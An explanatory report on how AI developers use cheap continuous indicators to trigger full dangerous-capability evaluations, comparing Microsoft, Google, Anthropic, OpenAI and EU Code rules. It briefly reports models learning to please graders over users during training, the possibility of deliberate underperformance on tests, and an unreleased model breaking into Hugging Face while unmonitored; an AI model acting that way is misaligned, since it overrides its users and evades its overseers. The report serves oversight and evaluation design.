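# Using cheap continuous indicators to trigger full AI evaluations, and keeping the indicators trustworthy

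## Why evaluations are split into a cheap stage and an expensive stage

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Developers test these models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise them. A thorough test takes specialists weeks or months, but the model changes faster than that. Its developer keeps saving new versions during training, and after release it can gain abilities when someone gives it better tools. Developers therefore run cheap automated tests often, and reserve the thorough test for a few fixed occasions and for when the cheap tests suggest that something has changed.

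### What a full evaluation involves

A *full evaluation* is the expensive, comprehensive test whose result a developer treats as the best available answer. Much of the work is *elicitation*, which means using prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to bring out the most a model can do. Without elicitation, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because it may have refused to help or had poor tools, and a determined attacker would get around both problems. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on testing for severe risks, evaluators use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps). They may also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

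Evaluators then give the model long tasks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes several. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven research-engineering problems, each limited to eight hours on one to six high-end graphics processors. PaperBench requires an agent to reproduce twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, and an AI judge grades the attempts against 8,316 criteria.

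Full evaluations also need people. In red-teaming, specialists try every method they can think of to get a harmful result out of the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a related exercise in which experts try the model on real tasks from their own field and report on what it can do. In a human trial, researchers give the model to one group of volunteers but not another, and compare how far each group gets with, say, a laboratory procedure. Even automated tasks often need human results to compare the scores with. Experts made 71 attempts at the RE-Bench problems, which at eight hours each comes to as much as 568 hours of work.

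Scaffolds and prompting methods keep improving, so OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model could do in real use. Even a full evaluation can therefore produce a false negative, and every calculation that uses that result as the standard will contain the error.

### What it costs

The automated parts of a full evaluation can cost thousands of dollars. Hugging Face estimates that running a single agent through PaperBench once costs about $9,500, and that a run of GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, costs up to $2,829. A single run is also weak evidence of how reliably an agent performs. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight runs. Eight runs of PaperBench would cost more than $75,000.

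*AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into the proof language Lean, provides newer cost figures. Nine current models made 3,069 attempts at a total cost of $125,606, or about $14,000 per model and $41 per attempt. Failed attempts accounted for 61.8% of the total, and more than half of it was spent on tasks that at most one model could solve. Evaluators need those tasks to tell whether a model has just acquired an ability, so dropping them is not a good way to save money. Lean proofs are not dangerous, but this pattern of spending probably carries over to other long tasks.

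Public figures for expert labour are mostly durations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months (24 person-months) to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out six weeks on site to review the company's own alignment evaluations, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the two organisations intend a follow-on of about eight weeks. These pilots have a wide remit, so they mark the upper end of what a deep assessment takes. Many outside evaluators get far less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often have little time and limited access and information,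 which can make their work less rigorous.

### What can run on every checkpoint

Some tests are cheap enough to run on every *checkpoint* (a version of a model saved during or after training). *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reports that, at April 2025 prices, Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, cost $197 to run on GPT-4.5, an expensive model for its day, and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost $81 on GPT-4.5 and $1.09 on DeepSeek-R1.

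The gap widens when a developer has many checkpoints to evaluate. Pythia, a family of research models, has 154 checkpoints per model. Running Cybench on all 154 at the higher price would cost about $30,000. Running PaperBench once on each would cost about $1.5 million, and running it eight times on each would cost $11.7 million. Repeating an assessment on the scale of Apollo's 154 times would take its six people 51 years. Even cheap tests become expensive when repeated often enough, and Hugging Face cites a finding that evaluating checkpoints can cost more than the original training.

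For question-and-answer tests, the full evaluation can be made almost cheap enough to do without two stages. Researchers cut the computation for HELM, a large suite from Stanford, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got almost the same ranking of models. Others cut the MMLU knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. But Hugging Face reports savings of only 2 to 3.5 times for agent tasks, and no general method for tests in which the agent has to train other models. Researchers have had less success shrinking tests that are closer to real work. Most of these savings also preserve only the ranking of models, whereas a developer watching for danger needs to know how close a model is to a fixed level.

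### The two-stage design

The cheap stage uses an *indicator*, a measurement that the developer takes often to decide whether to run a full evaluation. The *critical level* is the capability or behaviour at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. The *alert level* is the indicator value that triggers a full evaluation. Developers set it below the critical level because the model may keep improving while the evaluators work. The distance between the two levels is the *safety buffer*. *Detection delay* is the time from the actual change in the model to the decision made in response, including the wait for the next reading, the full evaluation and the deliberation afterwards.

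Suppose the indicator is the share of 200 short hacking exercises that a model solves, and past full evaluations suggest that models reach the critical level for cyberattacks when they solve about 60%. An alert level of 45% leaves a buffer of 15 percentage points. If scores rise by 5 points a month, the buffer lasts three months, which is long enough for a six-week evaluation. If a new training method raises the score by 20 points at once, the model can pass 60% before the evaluation starts. The 60% is also only an estimate, based on however many models have done both the exercises and a full evaluation.

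OpenAI uses this two-stage structure under other names. It calls its automated tests "Scalable Evaluations" and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance, and it calls the expert work that checks them a "Deep Dive". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company chose this approach because advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and automated tests can keep up. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company is revising the framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyber capability. The approach also suits smaller developers. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies behind the frontier, starts from preliminary, low-cost evaluations.

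Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument from outside the companies in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they recommend tracking several leading indicators in real time. They also warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Once every new model scores close to the maximum on an indicator, it can no longer be used to detect further gains.

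Developers can also use cheap tests for a worse purpose, which is to replace the expensive ones. When OpenAI published the framework in 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that the company had shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness credited automation with helping it strike a good balance. That may be right, but it depends on how the saved time is used. The cheap stage is worthwhile if the time goes into deeper or better-timed full evaluations. If models are released earlier instead, the indicator is the only basis for judging any model that stays below the alert level.

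### Four outcomes

In a hypothetical example, evaluators with unlimited money run a full evaluation on each of 200 checkpoints from many training runs and find 10 at or above the critical level. Comparing these results with the indicator's sorts the checkpoints into four groups.

| | Critical level crossed | Critical level not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator flagged it | 9 (caught) | 19 (false alarm) |
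| Indicator did not flag it | 1 (missed) | 171 (rightly passed over) |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true crossings of the critical level that the indicator flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of cases below the critical level that the indicator flags anyway, here 19 of 190, or 10%. Because crossings are rare, a false-alarm rate that sounds low can still mean that most full evaluations find no crossing. Here, the indicator triggers 28 full evaluations, and 19 of them find none. Some of those 19 are still useful, because a developer who leaves a safety buffer wants to know when a model is close to the critical level.

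At $75,000 each, 28 full evaluations cost $2.1 million and 200 cost $15 million, so the developer saves $12.9 million on full evaluations. But the one missed checkpoint goes on to further training or release without the safeguards it needs.

In practice, the developer does not run full evaluations on the 172 checkpoints that the indicator did not flag, so it sees only the top row of the table. It knows about nine crossings but not how many others the indicator missed, so it cannot calculate the indicator's sensitivity from the flagged cases alone. It can fix this by running some full evaluations that do not depend on a flag. A *backstop evaluation* is a full evaluation run on a fixed schedule, regardless of the indicator's value. A *random audit* is a full evaluation of a randomly chosen case that the indicator did not flag.

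### Capability and behaviour

A capability is something a model can do when someone sets it up well and asks, while a behaviour is something it does, with some frequency, in the conditions it encounters. Google DeepMind's *An early warning system for novel AI risks* makes the same distinction between a model's dangerous capabilities and its tendency to use them for harm. A developer may want to monitor either, but the choice affects how often to test and how much data to collect.

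Capabilities mostly grow over months, as developers train larger models and write better scaffolds, so repeated measurements can show a trend. Capabilities sometimes jump, and OpenAI also tests minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain. A behaviour, however, can appear within a single training run. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when a grader scores its output highly, so it may learn to get high scores instead of doing the task. Apollo Research reports from earlier work with OpenAI that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training continues. Testing only before and after the run would show that something had changed but not when, and nobody would know until the run had ended.

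Developers therefore also pay attention to training itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment and with adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before its public release. Deep assessments need checkpoints too. According to the plan quoted by thezvi, METR's part in the embedded pilots is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, partly by sampling its checkpoints.

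Capabilities and behaviours also require different amounts of evidence. One verified success usually proves that a model has a capability, but for a behaviour the rate matters, and ruling out a rare one takes many observations. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no instance in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so after n episodes without the behaviour, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 such episodes, which would cost about $123,000 at the $41 per attempt in *AutoformBench*.

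Training already produces many episodes, so a natural indicator of behaviour is a monitor, a program that checks records of those episodes for signs of cheating or deception. Monitoring takes less compute than a full evaluation, but it can still take a lot. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

The design can fail in three ways, whichever of the two a developer watches. The indicator may never have tracked the target, as when scores on short hacking exercises are only weakly related to success in long attacks. It may stop tracking the target, for instance when training raises the score without changing the underlying danger. Or it may track the target well but trigger the full evaluation too late, so that the model passes the critical level before the evaluators have finished.

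## The trigger rules that developers and regulators use now

Most of the rules for when a frontier model gets a full evaluation are company policies. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to September 2023. Microsoft traces its policy to the voluntary frontier safety commitments that it and fifteen other AI companies made in May 2024 with government support. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that affect which models a developer must assess and what it must document, but the developer still chooses the tests and the alert levels.

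The companies differ most in what triggers a full evaluation. Microsoft relies on general benchmarks, Google on a judgement that a model has changed, and OpenAI on a committee's interpretation of automated test results. Until 2026, Anthropic relied on the amount of computing power used and the date.

### General benchmarks at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, as revised in February 2026, uses benchmarks for general skills as its indicator. The skills are reasoning, science and mathematics, work with long texts, spatial understanding, software engineering, and autonomy, which includes planning and tool use. Microsoft treats these skills, which are not dangerous in themselves, as precursors of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a destructive cyberattack. It considers general benchmarks the most useful early sign for now,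 and intends to move towards direct tests of the dangerous capabilities as those tests improve.

Microsoft runs the benchmarks during pre-training (the initial training on a very large body of data), when pre-training ends, after post-training (the later phase that prepares the model for use), and before deployment. Because the first test happens during pre-training, staff can pause and review the model before the run ends. Microsoft then repeats the assessment at least every six months to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools.

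The assessment applies to any model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or New York's RAISE Act. It also applies when Microsoft fine-tunes a model, its own or another company's, with more than a third of the computing power used to train the base model. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing power another company used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the single arithmetic steps usually used to measure training compute), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

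One third is a lot of compute for fine-tuning. A developer could use far less to teach a model a good deal about one dangerous subject, without meeting the condition. Another rule covers some of these cases. Once a model has had a full evaluation, Microsoft runs another if the deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for example through significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous capability. This helps only if someone notices that the fine-tuning might affect such a capability.

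Microsoft admits a benchmark to the set only if the best models typically score below 70% on it. The benchmark also has to measure an advanced general capability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets, and it needs enough prompts to average out the randomness in a model's answers. Microsoft doesn't say how many prompts are enough, but a rough estimate is possible. If a model scores 70% on 200 questions, its score can vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of up to 3.2 percentage points. For the difference between two checkpoints, the standard deviation is up to 4.6 points, so a five-point rise could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 questions, these standard deviations fall to 1.0 and 1.4 points, and a five-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

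The 70% limit leaves room on the scale for the next improvement to show. It also means Microsoft has to keep replacing its benchmarks, because leading ones often saturate within two years, as Sarma and colleagues warned. Each replacement interrupts the record of past scores, and evaluators have to learn again what a given score implies about danger.

A model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" on these benchmarks goes on to the full evaluation, which Microsoft calls a deeper capability assessment. This standard is relative to the best models of the day, whereas the critical level depends on what a model could help someone do. The standard works well while the frontier is below the critical level, because the first model to cross that level will be a frontier model, but it works less well afterward. Suppose the best models pass the critical level in March and a smaller model matches their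 March scores in December. The frontier has advanced by then, so on a literal reading the smaller model doesn't count as frontier, although it is just as dangerous as the March models were. The legal definitions might still bring it in for the benchmark assessment, but somebody would have to notice that the comparison with the frontier was out of date.

In the full evaluation, evaluators apply as much elicitation as the attackers they have in mind could manage. They then rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability, using qualitative descriptions of each level. Microsoft can deploy a model rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards, but one rated high or critical first needs further review and stronger protections. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk sufficiently. Internal experts independent of the development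 team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, who sometimes test the model themselves and sometimes only review Microsoft's own testing.

### Alert thresholds at Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, comes closer to the textbook two-stage design, with a named critical level and alert level and an explicit safety buffer. Google calls the critical level a "Critical Capability Level" and defines it as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. In April 2026, Google added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that would be significant but less than severe.

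Google runs a full evaluation before it first deploys a new frontier model outside the company. It fully evaluates a later version of the same model only if two conditions are met: the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A version that became much better at translation might meet the first condition but not the second. Google exempts low-risk external deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers, if its responsible governance body accepts the remaining risk.

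To find out whether a version has changed enough, staff carry out a "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints after a post-training run. Much of this takes almost no effort. They look at the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. If the change looks important, they may run light versions of Google's "early warning evaluations", which test specific dangerous scenarios, to confirm that the model is still below the critical level.

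Google compares each version with the last checkpoint that had a full evaluation, which matters because small changes can accumulate. If five successive updates after a full evaluation each raise a benchmark score by 3 points, the fifth version scores 15 points higher than the one that was evaluated. A developer that compared each update only with its predecessor would see only 3-point gains, and could move far from its last fully evaluated version without ever recording a material change.

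Google designs its alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full evaluation. The buffer below the critical level therefore has to cover the growth expected between full evaluations. If scores rise by 5 points a month and full evaluations are six months apart, the buffer needs to be at least 30 points, so a critical level of 60% calls for an alert threshold no higher than 30%. Google reserves the right to test more often or move the thresholds if progress suggests the buffer has become too small. An alert threshold may also combine scores with expert opinion and other information, which makes it harder to game but also harder for an outsider to check.

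When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consults internal and external experts as needed, and draws up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. But if Google finds the risk acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold.

Raising an alert threshold after a false alarm can be reasonable. Suppose the threshold is 45%, evaluators think the critical level is 60%, and a model scores 47%. The full evaluation shows that the model is much less dangerous than expected, and evaluators now put the critical level at about 70%. Moving the alert to 55% keeps the original buffer of 15 points and avoids another unnecessary alarm next month. If the evaluators had learned nothing new about the critical level, the same move would cut the buffer to 5 points, or one month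 of growth. Because the new threshold is the same in both cases, anyone judging the update needs to see the revised estimate of the critical level and the evidence for it. This matters because repeated false alarms will always create some pressure to raise the threshold.

For machine-learning research, Google may use its own record of speeding up that research to judge how near a model is to the critical level. It allows this because it does not expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does to automate AI research. In most other areas, outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google's evaluators did, so the evaluators have to be conservative. Google collects this record in the course of ordinary work, but only after staff have been using the model.

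### Compute and the calendar at Anthropic

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required Anthropic to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Neither trigger depended on testing the model first. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that reaches the same result with half the computing power counts as doubling compute. The three-month limit covered improvements that needed no new training run.

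With a compute trigger, the developer can schedule the evaluation in advance, because it knows roughly how much compute a run will use before the run starts. A model also cannot delay the evaluation by performing badly on purpose. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model has learned. Where a rule also sets a time limit, that limit probably triggers many of the evaluations. A company whose effective compute grew tenfold in a year would pass a fourfold increase about every seven months, so a three-month limit would nearly always come first.

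The policy included a safety buffer. Evaluators were supposed to set the alert level so that reaching the critical level would take at least a further sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model falls just short of the alert level in one evaluation, its effective compute can grow fourfold before the next, which leaves a factor of at least 6/4, or 1.5, before the critical level. If training continues during the next evaluation, that margin has to cover the time it takes to finish the evaluation and put stronger safeguards in place.

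In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the policy and published a review of how well it had kept to the old one. It reported that it had fallen short in four ways:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month limit, having used the extra time to improve elicitation.
- It replaced the provisional tasks for testing autonomy that the policy specified, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring a change to the policy as well.
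- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step) and best-of-N (taking several answers and keeping the best).
- In one domain, evaluators had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic concluded that none of this posed more than minimal risk to the safety of its models. Three days in three months is trivial. The missing elicitation is more serious, because it can keep a model's results below the alert level when they should exceed it. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low and began to track the gaps systematically.

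Anthropic wrote that its techniques could not give confident predictions of the buffer, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It considered this acceptable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The rule's fourfold and sixfold figures work only if someone can predict how a sixfold increase in compute will affect a dangerous capability. Without that prediction, the rule still determines when evaluators test a model, but nobody can be sure that the alert level is low enough.

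The new policy kept the fourfold compute trigger and extended the time limit from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter deadline had led to rushed elicitation and lower-quality evaluations. Frequent evaluations that underestimate a model can be worse than rarer ones that don't, but Anthropic also extended the deadline after missing one. Whether six months is short enough depends on how fast the capability is growing.

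Version 2 of the policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case about the risks of misaligned models once a model could automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In early 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but acknowledged that confidently ruling it out through full evaluations was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already committed to the simpler rule of writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This trigger compares a new model with a known one, so nobody has to decide exactly where the critical level lies.

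Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models together, along with a roadmap of safety goals. It can also publish updates on individual models between the regular reports, and version 3.3, of May 2026, refined the approach to those updates. The focus has moved from when to test the next model to whether the company's published account of its risks is still correct, so a continuous indicator now has to show when a report has gone out of date.

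Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can pause development even where the policy does not require it. Under version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

Version 3.1 also clarified a critical level concerning AI that doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic confirmed that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If researchers write code twice as fast but the supply of computing power limits their experiments, their productivity may double while the rate of progress rises by much less. An indicator based on staff productivity would then raise the alarm too early.

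### Automated tests and a committee at OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, appears to be still in force. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, and Constantin noted that most of it then dated back to December 2023. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version. In November, CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", after rating an earlier cyber model "High". These are the two levels that version 2 uses.

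OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. If a model reaches Critical, the framework commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard. For cyberattacks, a model is High if it can, for instance, automate an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

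OpenAI runs the automated tests on every covered model before deployment. The framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of these levels in a way that existing safeguards do not address. That includes important agents that only OpenAI staff use, and can include a change in how people use an old model, such as opening it to fine-tuning. If forecasts suggest that a model might pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI tests a suitable checkpoint.

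The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has reached the level and recommend safeguards, decide that the model has not reached it, or ask for a Deep Dive if the group needs more evidence. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

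A high score on the automated tests does not automatically start a full evaluation. The committee can skip the Deep Dive and go straight to safeguards, which is the cautious choice and saves weeks. It can also skip the Deep Dive after a low score, in which case its decision depends entirely on the automated tests. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal obligations, OpenAI acknowledges that some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new level, but that a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI also reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a level only because it could not rule this out.

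OpenAI uses a forecast as its safety buffer. If a system appears likely to cross a level, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before any formal decision. The advisory group can also order a Deep Dive when automated tests suggest that a model is nearing Critical. This approach is more flexible than a fixed distance on a score, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

OpenAI applied these rules to its Astra model in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reports that a few days of internal evaluations showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. From these results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It acted before it had a final answer. It paused work on the model, according to Constantin, and has monitored all use of Astra with tools since 7 August. On 1 September,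 after further evaluations, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical level.

Here the preliminary stage was correct, and protection followed within days, weeks before the final determination. But this is only one case, and the indicator rose sharply in it.

In a much worse incident a few weeks earlier, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, while nobody was monitoring it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. If a developer turns on a safeguard only for models it believes are capable enough to need it, an estimate that is too low leaves the safeguard off for a model that needs it.

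OpenAI responded by requiring its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model, and it aims for an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Like Anthropic's threshold for sabotage reports, this threshold is a named model. It is easy to apply when a new model is better than Sol at everything, but less clear when the new model is weaker overall and stronger at hacking.

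OpenAI has also begun to move away from waiting for an alert. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of an activity, as used in aviation and nuclear power. Training would stop unless someone had made the case for continuing, so a broken indicator would do less harm than under an alert level, where training continues unless a measurement goes too high. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, and it has not finished a framework for the practice.

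OpenAI already does part of this by requiring safety reviews before internal use and before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, overseen by the board committee. The reviewers consider whether the safeguards as a whole are enough for the model's capabilities and the access it will have, so a wrong estimate of its capabilities can still mislead them.

### Lighter evaluations under the EU Code of Practice

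The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, and it allows for lightweight evaluations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the company's public summary of its compliance with the Code. OpenAI has kept its separate Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

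The legal framework and the Preparedness Framework have different scopes, so a model could need attention under one and not the other. The legal framework depends on compute thresholds set in the law, and it defines an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework has no compute threshold, but it defines harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

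Under the Code, OpenAI documents its risk assessment for each covered model in a Model Report. It updates the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. This can happen, for example, when further training has materially changed the model's capabilities, new uses have increased the risk, or a serious incident has occurred. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is necessary.

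OpenAI says it will not consider one necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under an appendix to the Code.

OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations to decide whether a model needs more safeguards or a new report. It may do so at suitable trigger points, such as when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has changed. These evaluations are separate from the full risk assessment and optional, since OpenAI commits only to running them "from time to time".

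This arrangement gives the light evaluation more influence than it might seem. To leave a report unchanged on the ground that a model's capabilities have not changed, OpenAI needs some evidence, and a light evaluation is the obvious source. If that evaluation misses a real improvement, the regulator keeps reading an outdated report. The exemption for an imminent release is less troubling, because a new covered model has to go through OpenAI's tests before deployment anyway.

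The legal route still helps outsiders identify which companies are responsible for compliance. Under the EU Code, it is OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk. Under California's law, it is OpenAI OpCo LLC. OpenAI must also review the framework at least once a year and, if it finds that it has not complied with the Code, draw up a plan to correct this.

### The rules side by side

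| Rule | What the developer measures | When | What leads to a full evaluation or report | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | General benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70% | Four stages of development, then at least every six months | Frontier-level performance | Experts outside the development team decide on external evaluators |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Model characteristics, general benchmarks, light early warning evaluations | After post-training runs, on various checkpoints | First external release, or a material change that could undermine the earlier risk decision | A governance body can exempt low-risk releases |
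| Anthropic, 2023 | Effective compute and elapsed time | Continuously | Fourfold increase, or three months | Automatic |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Effective compute and elapsed time | Continuously | Fourfold increase, or six months | Automatic |
| Anthropic, version 3, 2026 | Risk across all deployed models | Regular Risk Reports, with off-cycle updates | A change in the risk from an individual model | Anthropic; its Trust can request external review |
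| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Automated tests with levels set in advance | Before each covered deployment, sometimes during development | A request from the Safety Advisory Group | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides, board committee oversees |
| OpenAI, under the EU Code | Optional light evaluations | At trigger points; decision on the report every six months | Reasonable grounds to believe the risk decision no longer holds | OpenAI, with oversight by the board of its Irish company |

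These rules give exact numbers only for time, compute and the choice of benchmarks. Whether an indicator result leads to a full evaluation mostly depends on a phrase such as "frontier capabilities" or "material change", or on a committee. Anthropic's early policy was the exception, because anyone who knew the dates and the compute could check whether an evaluation was due. This also allowed Anthropic to report that it had been three days late. It would be much harder to show that Google had overlooked a material change, or that OpenAI's advisory group should have asked for a Deep Dive but didn't.

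There are good reasons to leave room for judgement. A fixed rule can force evaluators to spend weeks on a model that has barely changed, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a rigid deadline can make the evaluation worse. A developer could keep the judgement and still let others check it by recording the indicator's value and the reasons each time it decides against a full evaluation. An auditor could then compare those decisions with what later evaluations found.

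Three of the rules use a six-month interval, but for different things. At Microsoft it is the longest gap between lightweight assessments. In Anthropic's 2024 policy it was the longest gap between full evaluations, and for OpenAI under the EU Code it is the gap between decisions about whether to update a report. If a regulator wrote "every six months" into a law without specifying which of these it meant, developers could choose the least demanding.

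OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, recommends that developers agree on shared capability thresholds based on perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the probability a model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) has a geometric mean of one in eight over a text, its perplexity on that text is 8. Measuring perplexity takes little enough compute to repeat on every checkpoint, and the value changes gradually as the model improves.

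Under the proposal, a developer that reached a threshold would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going further. At the first threshold, the main criterion would be monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI has published its own perplexity progress over time as a first step. It complains that it has to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A shared threshold would address this only if every developer measured perplexity on the same text and in the same way, because a model's perplexity can differ widely between a novel and a page of computer code.

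## Choosing what to measure between full evaluations

Besides perplexity, developers can use several measurements between full evaluations: training compute, indices of general capability, automated tests of component skills, how much the laboratory's own staff use AI, a model's internal activations, and incident reports. These differ in cost, noise, how often developers can take them, and how much advance warning they provide.

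### The candidates

Training compute and loss take almost no extra work to measure, since the developer plans the compute in advance and the training software calculates the loss at every step. Loss is the average of −ln(p), measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 8 is a loss of about 2.08 nats. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but because it is an average over all tokens, it may hardly change when the model acquires a dangerous skill that affects only a few of them. Loss on pre-training text is also of little use for predicting what reinforcement learning or better tools will add later.

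A general capability index summarises a model's overall ability in one number. One such index is the first principal component of many benchmark scores, which is the weighted average that accounts for the most variation between models. Another is an Elo rating based on people's choices between two models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared both indices with training compute and release date as predictors, using 38 models. They fitted a curve to older models and used it to predict newer models' scores on six benchmarks. The typical error (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses) was 6.8 percentage points for the principal component, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for training compute and 14.6 for release date. An index is therefore a better guide than compute, but it requires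 running benchmarks or collecting votes.

Tests of component skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or correcting a mistake in a laboratory protocol, are more directly related to the danger. A run costs tens or hundreds of dollars, as with Cybench. Scores are noisy because the number of tasks is limited and results vary between attempts. Sarma and colleagues also suggest tracking time horizons (the length of the tasks an agent can complete on its own) and scores on private benchmarks.

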